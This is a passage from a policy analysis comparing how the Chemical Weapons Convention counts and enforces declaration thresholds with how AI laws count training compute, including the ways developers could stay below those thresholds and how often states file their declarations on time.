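Some plants make a listed chemical in one step and consume it in the next without taking it out of the pipes, which the industry calls captive use. Forming the chemical through a reaction meets the treaty's definition of production, but the firm never sells the chemical and may never weigh it.

The negotiators had a paper on captive use of Schedule 1 chemicals as early as 1992. In 2003 members settled the easy cases first by excluding "transient intermediates", which exist too briefly to isolate. In November 2004 they decided that a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical counts if it is stable enough to isolate, even if the plant never isolates it in normal operation. By-products and waste count on the same terms. They cited the risk of "uneven application" but did not name the states that had read the treaty differently. A year later they extended the rule to Schedule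 1, although their scientific advisers knew of no current example.

Because firms often don't measure these flows, the handbook allows them to declare a calculated figure.

A related rule prevents firms from counting the same material repeatedly. Some processes consume a Schedule 2 chemical, regenerate it and reuse it. Under a May 1997 decision, a firm running a continuous process of this kind counts the amount in the system plus whatever it adds during the year to replace losses. A firm with 800 kg in circulation that adds 300 kg to replace losses counts 1.1 tonnes, however many times it reuses the chemical.

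### Sites, buildings and past years

The Convention defines a plant site as one or more plants in the same locality, under one operational control and with shared infrastructure. For unlisted organic chemicals, the 200-tonne threshold applies to the whole site. If one plant carries out every step of a multi-step process, only the final organic product counts. If one plant passes an intermediate to another on the same site, both the intermediate and the product count.

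A firm that turns 150 tonnes of an intermediate into 150 tonnes of product counts 150 tonnes if it uses one plant, and declares nothing. If it uses two plants, it counts 300 tonnes and must declare the site. The treaty describes a plant as a "relatively self-contained area, structure or building", and the OPCW lists confusion over the number of plants among the most common problems in these declarations.

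Whether a site counts also depends on the period the threshold covers. The Schedule 2 threshold covers the previous three calendar years, so a site that consumed two tonnes of a part B chemical in 2022 and none since would have had to appear in the declarations due in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The treaty has included this rule from the start, but several states send nothing for sites whose activity has dropped. The Secretariat then can't tell whether a site has fallen below the threshold or the government has forgotten to declare it.

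Members could have solved this by requiring notice of closure, but in 1997 they only asked for voluntary notice. A 2003 review conference asked the Executive Council to consider a requirement, but by 2008 the Council had not taken up the issue. Notice was still voluntary in 2022. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for AI companies was stricter, requiring seven reports after a company fell out of scope.

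If a state sends no update on a site that makes unlisted organic chemicals, the Secretariat keeps the site on its list with the old figures until the state removes it. As a result, inspectors have travelled to plants that no longer qualified. In 2008 the Secretariat urged states to replace the entire list each year. States now do this for 99% of these sites, and the number of wasted trips has fallen.

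### Exempt products

The treaty exempts sites that produce only hydrocarbons, which contain nothing but carbon and hydrogen, or only explosives. In May 1997 members also excluded polymers and oligomers, which are long and short chains of repeating units. They never agreed how short an oligomer can be, so the handbook recommends three or more units as a rule of thumb. A plastics factory that makes its own monomer, the single unit from which the chain is built, may still have to declare the monomer.

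The exemption for hydrocarbons applies only to sites that make them "exclusively". The *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme* (2006), a handbook for firms, says that a site that makes any other unlisted organic chemical must add its hydrocarbons to the total. A refinery that makes only hydrocarbons is exempt even at a million tonnes, but it would have to be declared if it also made five tonnes of an alcohol. Some National Authorities and plant staff believed that hydrocarbons never count and so declared the wrong production ranges.

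Firms and governments also declared too much. Some pesticide and drug makers reported "production" when they had only bought active ingredients and blended them. Others counted polymers, or sulfuric acid, which contains sulfur but no carbon. The OPCW attributes a large proportion of its unnecessary OCPF inspections to such misinterpretations.

### Facilities that states left out

Missing declarations are harder to find than unnecessary ones, because nobody inspects a plant that never appears on a list. The 2015 working group found that different readings of the rules had led some states not to declare certain types of facility. The disagreements mainly concerned plants that make mixtures of unlisted organic chemicals and plants that use biological processes. Some governments had written their own exemptions into national law or guidance for industry, using widely varying criteria.

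The working group concluded that the treaty does not exempt plants because of the purity of their product or the method they use. The treaty's low-concentration rules apply only to scheduled chemicals, and almost every reaction yields a mixture anyway. The group therefore advised that all plants above the tonnage threshold should report unless the OPCW's members explicitly exempt a product or industry.

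The group named no states and gave no number of missing plants, so the size of the gap is unknown. Firms that relied on these national exemptions were following their own government's rules, and prosecuting them would have achieved nothing. The gap also makes national figures hard to compare. A country with few declared OCPFs may have a small chemical industry or may define OCPFs narrowly, and the same inconsistency affects which sites are selected for inspection.

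### What counts as training

AI laws face the same problem, and they don't all answer it in the same way.

| Rule | Threshold | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Work meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications |
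| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Similar to California's law, with detailed rules still to come |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Computing power used to train the model, with no counting rule |

The European description comes from recital 111 of the Act, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add detail. The Commission consulted the public for a month in spring 2025 and published the guidelines on 18 July, about two weeks before the duties took effect. It moved far faster than the OPCW's members, but it did not need 190 governments to agree. The Commission is also the only enforcer of these duties, so the 27 EU countries can't each develop their own interpretation. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

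The guidelines describe how to estimate training compute either from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, or from the model's design and the amount of data it processed. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether the rules for general-purpose models cover them. That is probably true for most companies, whose models are far from any threshold. For a model near one, the answer may depend on which work the developer counts.

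**Failed runs.** A training run can go wrong after weeks, and the developer may discard it or restart from an earlier saved version. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting all of a project's compute, including recomputation and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise omit substantial parts of their work. The argument against counting discarded runs is that they add nothing directly to the finished model, so including them makes the total a worse guide to what the model can do. The chemical rule on captive use counts stable waste, but its purpose is to reveal what a plant can make. A regulator interested in a developer's capacity has more reason to count failed runs than one interested in a single model.

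Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. The EU counts the compute used to generate this text. California's definition covers the original training run and what follows it, so it is doubtful whether data generated before the run counts. *Practical Principles* would count the compute a developer uses for its own data work but exclude the compute used to create resources that were already public.

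California names reinforcement learning, and the EU's wording covers it as a form of fine-tuning. The remaining question is how to measure it. The model first makes many attempts at a problem, then the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. The attempts resemble a captive intermediate, since the process makes them, uses them and discards them. Producing them can take more computation than the adjustments, so a developer that counted only the adjustments could report a much smaller figure.

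Some AI models are also exempt, much as hydrocarbons are. The Commission's 10^23 FLOP marker for a general-purpose model applies only if the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained only to transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather is outside the rules even above that figure. This exemption leaves more room for dispute than the one for hydrocarbons, because chemists can identify a hydrocarbon from its formula, but deciding whether a model's range of tasks is "narrow" takes judgement.

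### One model, four totals

Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if the counting rule includes all three.

| Counting rule | Total FLOP | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.0 × 10^25 | No |
| California's list, read literally | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
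| Fine-tuning counts if it exceeds 15% of pre-training | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The EU's list | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The choice makes no difference under the AI Act, because the model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 however its compute is counted. It matters for anyone who combines the American threshold with the European counting rule, or assumes that the two laws count the same compute.

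Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) proposed the 15% rule in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* because the American order left the treatment of fine-tuning unclear. They found that fine-tuning improved a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. Here reinforcement learning uses almost 19% of the pre-training compute, so it counts. But some models in the paper improved markedly on narrow tasks after fine-tuning with less than 10% of their original compute. A 15% rule would miss those models, and a regulator may be worried about just such a narrow skill.

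Outsiders couldn't tell which side of the threshold the model in the example is on either, without the developer's records. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, far more than the gap between 9.5 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26.

*Practical Principles* recommends that developers itemise their compute instead of reporting one total. A regulator could then apply its own rule to the separate figures, and could change the rule later without asking developers to report again. It would also see when a model is near the threshold, which it could not learn if developers reported only whether the threshold had been crossed.

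### Models built from other models

In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it has to document only its own changes and new training data. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the one-third figure as a presumption. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, which the Commission assesses case by case.

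A relative threshold gives odd results for the largest models. The model in the example took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP on the EU's count, so someone could use up to about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP to modify it before crossing the threshold, more than three times the amount at which a new model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Someone modifying a model trained with 10^23 FLOP would cross the threshold at about 3 × 10^22. The company modifying a model also needs to know how much compute the original took, which few developers publish.

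California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed number instead. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model. The bill's successor, SB 53, counts compute used for later modifications toward a model's total, but it applies to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 1.5 × 10^25, the finished model exceeds the threshold, but neither company appears to be covered.

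Distillation is harder to count. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and needs much less compute to reach a given level of performance. Pistillo and Villalobos found that neither the American order nor the AI Act made clear whether such reuse counts when the teacher is below the threshold. They suggest assuming that distillation reduces compute by up to about tenfold, so a student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might be treated like a model trained with 2 × 10^26. They acknowledge that their estimates of the reduction come from experiments that were not designed to measure it, which makes a tenfold multiplier a weak basis for a legal duty. New York's legislature took a simpler approach in the first version of the RAISE Act, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

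Developers can also merge two models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. If each parent used 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the merged model's total is either 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP or close to zero, depending on whether the parents' training counts. The AI Act's word "cumulative" supports the larger figure, as does the Convention's rule for chemicals that pass between plants, which counts both the intermediate and the product.

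### How many chips make a cluster

Executive Order 14110 set a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second but did not specify their precision. Chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they work much faster with shorter ones. Based on Nvidia's published speeds for its H100, a widely used AI chip, the size of cluster that meets the threshold varies greatly with the precision used.

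| Assumed operation | Speed of one H100 (FLOP/s) | Chips needed for 10^20 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, standard | 6.7 × 10^13 | about 1.5 million |
| 16-bit | 9.9 × 10^14 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | about 51,000 |
| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 4.0 × 10^15 | about 25,000 |

The last row uses an advertised speed that assumes the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros. Training rarely allows that, but the order referred to a theoretical maximum. An operator with 60,000 chips would have had to report if the order counted 8-bit operations, but not if it counted 16-bit ones. Either interpretation is realistic, since DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic.

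The Commerce Department's 2023 export rules for AI chips already account for numerical precision by multiplying a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H100, for example, scores about 15,800 at either 8 or 16 bits. A cluster threshold that used the same measure would remove most of the ambiguity. Training compute needs a similar rule, because 10^26 operations in 8 bits take roughly half the chip time of 10^26 operations in 16 bits.

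The order's definition also covered only machines in a single data centre. If a company puts 60,000 H100s in each of two neighbouring buildings, each building can perform about 6 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, so the company has a reportable cluster only if the two buildings count as one data centre. Under the Convention's definition of a plant site, which considers common control and shared infrastructure, they would probably count as one site.

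Counting by plant site would not help with chips in different cities, because a plant site has to be in one locality. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra across multiple data centres, and Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to compute-based rules. For such a run, a regulator would learn more from the developer's total for the model than from a report on any one building.

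## Deliberately staying below a threshold

A company may train one AI model in several cities because no single site has enough electricity, or because it wants to keep each data centre below a reporting threshold for clusters. The arrangement looks the same either way, and regulators can rarely prove a motive, so it is more useful to ask what the company did in response to the threshold.

Some firms do less of whatever the rule counts, as when a chemical firm stores less of a toxic gas. Others carry on as before but divide the activity among sites, companies or years, or describe it in a way that the rule exempts. Still others file false figures.

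Splitting, relabelling and misreporting defeat the rule, but cutting back usually doesn't, because the threshold exists to identify large amounts of something dangerous and the firm now has less of it. But if the rule counts something that only roughly tracks the danger, as training compute does, a firm can reduce the number without reducing the danger.

### The bunching test

Economists look for tax avoidance by counting the people whose income falls just below the threshold for a higher tax rate. If there are far more than chance would explain, some of them have probably adjusted their income or their tax return. The same test works for factories whose production falls just below a declaration threshold.

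Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule applies to plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year, and an analyst knows the output of every plant, including those below the threshold. The analyst sorts the plants into 20-tonne bands, sets aside the bands closest to the threshold and fits a smooth curve to the others. The curve estimates how many plants would be near the threshold if the rule had no effect.

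| Yearly output (tonnes) | Plants predicted by the curve | Plants counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–160 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 160–180 | 45 | 44 | −1 |
| 180–200 | 40 | 62 | +22 |
| 200–220 | 36 | 19 | −17 |
| 220–240 | 32 | 27 | −5 |
| 240–260 | 29 | 29 | 0 |

The band just below the threshold has 22 more plants than predicted, and the two bands above it together have 22 fewer. A count of 40 typically varies by about six in either direction by chance, so chance is a poor explanation. Most likely, about 22 plants that would have made 200 to 240 tonnes either made slightly less or reported slightly less.

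The test can't distinguish real cutbacks from misreporting, because both produce the same excess of plants just below the threshold. It also misses most splitting. A firm that divides 300 tonnes equally between two sites adds two plants to the 140–160 band, where they don't stand out. An excess can also have an innocent cause, such as equipment that manufacturers sell in a standard size. Counts from before the rule existed help rule out such causes.

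In Massachusetts, whoever is responsible for hazardous waste contamination must hire a licensed contractor to assess how severe it is. Marion and West's *Socioeconomic Disparities in Privatized Pollution Remediation* found that the contractors' scores bunched substantially just below the thresholds that determine government oversight, and concluded that contractors favour the clients who pay them. The contamination has already happened by the time a contractor scores it, so the bunching is unlikely to result from people polluting less to stay below a threshold.

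### What the Convention's record can show

The OPCW keeps plant-level quantities confidential, so outsiders can't test whether sites cluster just below 30 or 200 tonnes. In most tiers the Secretariat couldn't test this either, because Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs declare only broad output ranges, and plants below the declaration threshold don't file site declarations.

Schedule 2 sites declare exact totals, so the Secretariat could check whether unusually many fall just below the inspection threshold. To do the same for the lower declaration threshold, it would need data from the governments that collect figures from small users. Britain collects them, but it has only nine Schedule 2 declarers, too few for a statistical test.

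No OPCW, government or academic study appears to have measured whether firms deliberately keep their output below the Convention's thresholds. The OPCW's 2015 working group on verification discussed plants missing from declarations, but attributed the gaps to unclear definitions and national exemptions.

The published totals put an upper limit on the number of declared sites that firms keep small enough to avoid inspection, because any such site is counted as declared but not inspectable. At the end of 2024, 26 Schedule 3 sites, 228 Schedule 2 sites and 176 OCPFs worldwide were declared but not inspectable. So at most 26 declared Schedule 3 sites could have been kept small to avoid inspectors, and most of them were probably small for ordinary reasons. The totals set no similar limit for sites kept just below the declaration threshold, because those sites don't appear in any count.

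The Convention also lets firms avoid declaration by splitting production between plant sites, because its thresholds apply to each site separately. A firm that makes 150 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in each of two towns declares neither site. If the firm made a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical instead, its output would still appear in the national totals. States declare no such totals for unlisted organic chemicals, so the 300 tonnes would not appear in any declaration.

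### Evidence from American chemical rules

Three American programmes outside the Convention give better evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs two. The Toxics Release Inventory makes firms publish the amounts of toxic chemicals they release each year, and the Risk Management Program makes sites with large stocks of hazardous substances plan for accidents. The Department of Homeland Security ran the third, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, from 2007 to 2023.

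For most chemicals, a facility must report to the Toxics Release Inventory if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds a year, or otherwise uses more than 10,000. The threshold depends on how much of a chemical the facility handles, while the report covers how much it releases. Suppose a plant cuts its use of a solvent from 10,400 pounds to 9,900 and its releases from 2,000 to 1,900. Actual releases fall by 100 pounds, but the public record shows a fall of 2,000 because the plant no longer has to report.

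Massachusetts collects enough data to estimate how often facilities deliberately stay below a reporting threshold. Under a 1989 state law, facilities must report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release. The forms also include an optional question about why a facility stopped reporting a chemical. Researchers can therefore identify facilities that dropped below the threshold but still used the chemical.

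*What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) used the Massachusetts data to estimate that non-reporting due to the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the observed fall in reported releases. It also found that ranking facilities into quartiles by their releases could put them in the wrong quartile up to 45% of the time. Both figures are upper bounds, and neither measures intent, because a plant that cut its solvent use to save money drops out of the record in the same way as one that cut it to avoid the paperwork.

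EPA has lowered the reporting thresholds for some of the most toxic substances. According to a separate presentation by Bennear (2008), the new thresholds are 10 pounds for mercury, from 2000, and 100 pounds for lead, from 2001. To avoid reporting under a 10-pound threshold, a facility has to give up mercury almost entirely.

Exemptions can matter as much as quantity thresholds. According to EWG (2021), an environmental campaign group, only 38 facilities reported discharges when EPA first collected reports on 172 of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS, although there were almost 30,000 potential dischargers. EWG thought the likely reason was an exemption for low concentrations, similar to the Convention's rule on mixtures. But many of the potential dischargers may have handled too little to report, and the gap doesn't show that any firm diluted its chemicals on purpose.

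**Risk Management Program.** According to EPA, a site must deregister within six months if its only covered process falls below the threshold. On EPA's *Risk Management Program De-registration Form* (2013), the owner ticks a reason: the site has reduced its stock below the threshold, stopped using the substance, closed, or something else. EPA can therefore distinguish sites that cut their stock from sites that closed. States, by contrast, don't have to tell the OPCW even that a site has closed.

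The answer doesn't show where the stock went. The Agricultural Retailers Association, a trade body, says about 3,300 bulk farm-chemical sites store enough ammonia to fall under the programme. According to a report by Agri-Pulse, a farm news service, the association also says that farmers, who are exempt when they use ammonia as fertiliser, now keep more of it themselves. If so, some of the danger has moved from regulated sites to unregulated ones. The association was objecting to stricter rules for its members at the time, and the report gives no figures for the shift.

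The largest documented response to a threshold comes from the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a programme that judged sites mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held. Spaulding (2012), testifying for the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that more than 1,800 facilities had removed all their listed chemicals since the programme began, and more than 900 others had reduced their stocks enough to lose their high-risk status. By comparison, about 2,900 facilities were classed as high-risk in 2015.

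These are the department's own tallies, with no comparison group, so they include sites that would have closed or changed products anyway. They also combine different responses. BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of trade unions and environmental groups, told Congress that some firms had moved chemicals from several sites into one or two, while others had switched to less hazardous substances. Consolidation leaves fewer sites to guard but doesn't reduce the total amount of chemicals.

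The programme also received wrong figures. In 2015 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the department had used unverified figures from the facilities to rate the risk of a toxic release. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported that a leak could cause harm up to 0.9 miles away, when the real distance was probably at least 2.4 miles, according to ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine. The facility may have miscalculated or lied. After the audit, the department said its new process would no longer rely on facilities for certain data, according to Currie's (2018) testimony for GAO.

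The programme's legal authority lapsed in July 2023. It would be very useful to know whether firms then built their stocks up again, but nobody can check. According to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*, the agency that ran the programme can no longer collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites, and it no longer keeps the old data in a form that the auditors could readily review.

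### Ways to stay below a compute threshold

Splitting works differently for AI than for chemicals. Two sites that each make 150 tonnes of a chemical have made 300 tonnes, but two models trained separately with 5 × 10^25 operations are not equivalent to one trained with 10^26. To get the benefit of the full amount, a developer has to put all the compute into one model. It can do this in stages, across several data centres or companies, but each stage has to build on the weights from the one before.

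Pistillo and Villalobos describe the simplest way to do this. A developer has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer continues training the old one, using an additional amount of compute that is also below the threshold. The EU's cumulative count covers both stages. Executive Order 14110 had no counting rule, so a developer could have argued that the two stages were separate.

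A group of companies could stay below a threshold by giving each stage of training to a different subsidiary. It could also start from a model that an unrelated developer has released, a case that California's law does not appear to cover.

Developers can also shift effort to later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, if the rule counts only the first stage. They can also relabel compute. For example, if a rule covers training but not data preparation, a developer has a reason to classify compute used to generate synthetic data as data preparation.

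Other techniques reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the savings for three of them.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Trains a model on a stronger model's outputs | Up to about tenfold |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training it | 20% to 76% |
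| More compute at run time | Lets the model work longer on each answer | About 100-fold, for 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute per answer |

The distillation estimate summarises very different results. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute. Another model, MiniMA, took 50 times less compute than the model it learned from. A smaller student model is usually weaker than its teacher, so the ratio of their compute overstates the saving for equal ability.

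Using more compute at run time appears to save a developer an enormous amount of training compute, but it adds to the cost of every answer. That would be expensive for a company with millions of users. The method makes more sense for someone who needs only a few very good answers, and that kind of user might concern a regulator worried about weapons research.

A developer that distils a model uses less compute, so it has cut back as the rule defines it. Developers also have good commercial reasons to distil, because small models are cheaper to run. If regulators care about what a model can do, distillation has the same result as avoidance whatever the motive, so asking developers why they distilled would achieve little.

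### Models near 10^25 and 10^26

Several authors have predicted that developers will game compute thresholds. Cohere, an AI company that such rules could regulate, made this prediction in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), and Pistillo and Villalobos quote a similar warning from Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar. None of them gives an example of a developer that has done it, and public estimates of training compute don't clearly show one.

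In Epoch AI's 2025 list, nearly half of the estimates fall between the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about twice that. If developers were keeping models below the threshold, there should be a gap just above it.

This is only weak evidence against avoidance. Estimates based on test scores can be wrong enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. A few dozen models are also too few for a bunching test. If the smooth curve predicted four models in a band, chance alone would often produce two or six. Developers released most of these models before the EU's duties began in August 2025, so they had less reason to avoid the threshold.

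Two ordinary design choices, model size and amount of training data, account for the compute of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP might otherwise raise suspicion. The model has about 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Alibaba said it trained the Qwen-2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives 7.8 × 10^24. Alibaba released the model in September 2024, almost a year before the EU's duties began. It could have chosen those sizes with the threshold in mind, but the figures can be explained without assuming that.

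It is similarly unclear whether developers have deliberately stayed below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above it at the end of December 2024, 14 months after the order. Hardware limits can explain this as well as deliberate avoidance. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at a third of its maximum 16-bit speed, would need about 140 days to reach the threshold, and few developers would commit a cluster to one training run for that long.

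xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, came out in February 2025, weeks after President Trump revoked the order. The timing might suggest that xAI had waited. But a cluster at the order's reporting threshold would need 53 days for that much computation even at its theoretical maximum speed. xAI therefore very probably began training while the order was still in force, and didn't let the threshold stop it. The order only required reports, so crossing the threshold cost a developer little.

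Stricter duties would give developers more reason to stay below the threshold. The evidence from 2024 and early 2025 is therefore of little use for predicting how developers will behave under the EU's rules, or under New York's from 2027.

### Rules against avoidance

The Convention requires forecasts for scheduled chemicals, and a similar rule would suit AI. According to the AI Act's recitals, providers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. A regulator could also compare the forecast with the final figure. If a developer planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and then reported 9.8 × 10^25, the regulator could ask what changed. The model may have stopped improving, which the developer's training logs should show.

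Because each stage of a split run builds on the previous stage's weights, a regulator can add up compute by model instead of by company or run. Each developer would report which model it started from and how much compute that model had already used. This is fairly easy to enforce between affiliated companies, since the parent company can get the records. California already includes affiliates' revenue when deciding which developers are "large", and it could treat their compute the same way. Between unrelated companies, the second developer may not know the first one's total, so the first would have to disclose it.

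In Massachusetts, a facility that exceeds the federal reporting threshold for one listed chemical must report every listed chemical of which it uses more than 10,000 pounds in total. The AI equivalent would require a developer with one model trained on more than 10^26 operations to also report all its models above, say, 10^25. That would cover a smaller model distilled from the developer's own largest one, but not a rival's model distilled from the same model.

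Regulators could go further and ask developers for their total compute in a year, much as the Convention asks for national totals. Splitting a run wouldn't change that figure. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the compute used to run a popular model can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A single total would hide a large training run among the compute used to serve customers, so developers would have to report training separately, which would give them a new reason to relabel training as something else.

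A regulator can guard against misreporting by asking for the number of chips, their type, the hours they ran and the precision of the arithmetic, then calculating the total itself. The Department of Homeland Security made a similar change after its audit. A developer can still lie about the inputs, but it has to invent several figures that are consistent with each other and with its electricity and cloud bills.

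None of these rules helps much when a developer keeps its compute low through distillation or better algorithms, because the total it reports is accurate. The European Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds matters most in these cases, since it removes much of the benefit of staying just under the threshold. The disadvantage is that a small developer can't be sure in advance whether the EU's rules will apply to it.

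Designation also depends on another measure of risk, usually a test of what the model can do, and developers can influence test results too. A regulator that lets developers choose and pay their own testers should expect scores to bunch just below the threshold, as they did in Massachusetts.

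## Getting declarations submitted

A reporting threshold is useful only if those above it report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, nearly a quarter of the governments that file an annual declaration of past activities still miss the deadline, many by only days or weeks. The AI rules are much newer, and no government seems to have published a filing rate for any of them.

### How often governments file on time

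Declarations covering 2023 were due by 30 March 2024. According to the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025), 88 states declared facilities or other activities for 2023, and 68 of them (77%) met the deadline. Of the other 20, ten filed within the next 30 days and ten took longer.

| Years described | States that filed late, year by year | Average |
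|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 20, 20, 32, 31, 36 | 27.8 |
| 2002–2006 | 30, 48, 42, 26, 34 | 36.0 |
| 2007–2012 | 47, 34, 44, 38, 38, 39 | 40.0 |
| 2013–2018 | 22, 17, 14, 16, 16, 8 | 15.5 |
| 2019–2023 | 28, 22, 15, 17, 20 | 20.4 |

The worst year was 2003, with 48 late states, and the best was 2018, with eight. Part of the early rise came from growing membership, which went from 87 states when the Convention took effect to 161 by March 2004. Membership can't explain the fall after 2012, because the Convention was still gaining members. The number of late states rose from eight to 28 with the declarations for 2019, which were due in March 2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic began.

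The on-time rate for a given year falls as late declarations arrive. The mid-year edition of the OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 83 states had declared their 2024 activities by the end of May 2025, 69 of them (83%) on time. Seven more states filed over the next ten months, so the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 90 states for 2024, 21 of them late. This lowers the on-time rate to 77%, the same as for 2023.

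Of the states with something to declare for 2025, 66 met the deadline of 31 March 2026, three fewer than the year before. If about 90 states again owed a declaration, about 73% of them met the deadline.

### Why the rate flatters governments

A declaration under the Convention includes information on Schedule 1 facilities, Schedule 2 and 3 plant sites, national totals and the list of OCPFs. If any one part arrives by the deadline, the OPCW treats the whole declaration as on time. A government could send a form for a single laboratory in February and the details of 200 chemical plants in August, and still be among the 77% counted as on time.

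The rate also leaves out states that file nothing. The Secretariat contacted eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but sent no declaration for 2023. Some may have had nothing left to declare. If all eight owed a declaration and never sent it, only 68 of 96 states, or 71%, filed on time.

The yearly chart can also omit very late declarations, because its cut-off is 31 December. Kuwait submitted its declaration for 2024 on 30 March 2026, almost a year late, so a chart with the usual cut-off would show 20 late states for 2024 and leave Kuwait out.

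The OPCW's annual report gives a lower figure for 2023, with 76 of 102 states (74.5%) on time. The 102 include 14 states that reported having nothing to declare. The Convention doesn't require these "nil" declarations, but six of the 14 states were counted as late in submitting them.

### Which governments are late

A count of late states gives the same weight to very different cases. Belgium, which has plants in every tier of the regime, sent its declaration for 2024 one day late, as did Iraq and Latvia. Ireland was two days late and Singapore four. Eleven states were more than 30 days late, but six of them (Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Guatemala, Nigeria, Tunisia and Turkmenistan) sent only national totals and listed no plants.

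Most countries with large chemical industries file on time. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States all met the deadline for 2024, so the record looks much better when measured by plant than by country. In 2024, the OPCW received new information on 99.5% of declarable OCPFs, though some of it arrived after the deadline.

Forecasts are on time more often than reports on past activities. For 2025, 21 of 23 states sent their Schedule 1 forecasts on time, and 37 of 39 did so for Schedules 2 and 3. The states that send forecasts mostly have established industries and experienced National Authorities, while many of those that report only past activities have a few ordinary plants or some trade in listed chemicals.

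Late filing causes practical problems even when the missing information is routine. Outdated information adds to the wasted inspection trips described earlier. Late national totals can also create false mismatches between importers' and exporters' figures, which the Secretariat then has to query, according to the OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2015* (2016).

### The first declarations

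The early record was far worse. Each state had to submit an initial declaration to the OPCW within 30 days of joining, but by late 1997 only 70 of the 101 states due to declare had done so, and some of their declarations were far from complete. The OPCW called this "technical non-compliance" and warned that it could seriously damage the Convention if it continued through 1998.

When OPCW membership reached 108, only 78 states had submitted declarations, nearly half of them late, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. In June 1998 the Executive Council asked for a list of the states that had sent no initial declaration or only part of one. The Director-General circulated the list to all members that November in *Status of Initial Declarations and Notifications* (1998).

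The remaining declarations arrived quickly in early 2000. By May every member had filed, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, which credited the Secretariat's efforts and the help of a few member states. The Secretariat had to continue this work because each new member also had to file. As of December 2002, nearly 97% of members had submitted an initial declaration, but many had missed the 30-day limit, according to GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2004).

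A few small states took much longer. Kiribati's industry declaration was due in November 2000 and still hadn't been sent at the end of 2015. Tonga's was due in July 2003 and was the only one still missing in May 2025. The practical loss from these missing declarations is probably small, but OPCW (2018) notes that the Secretariat cannot carry out its verification work in a state that has not declared.

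GAO also found that nearly a third of members had failed to submit their annual declarations on time as of October 2003, which would be about 50 states. The OPCW's chart shows only 30 late states for the declarations due that year, probably because it excludes states that had not filed by December or had nothing to declare. CBS News reported that the US State Department complained that the review "tarnishes the bright success" of the treaty. The department objected to the balance of the review, which also covered Russia's slow destruction of its weapons.

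### Why the United States was three years late

The best-documented delay involved the United States, which had one of the world's largest chemical industries. It was a member from the day the Convention took effect and submitted a version of its initial declaration in May 1997, but it did not declare its industry until the spring of 2000.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
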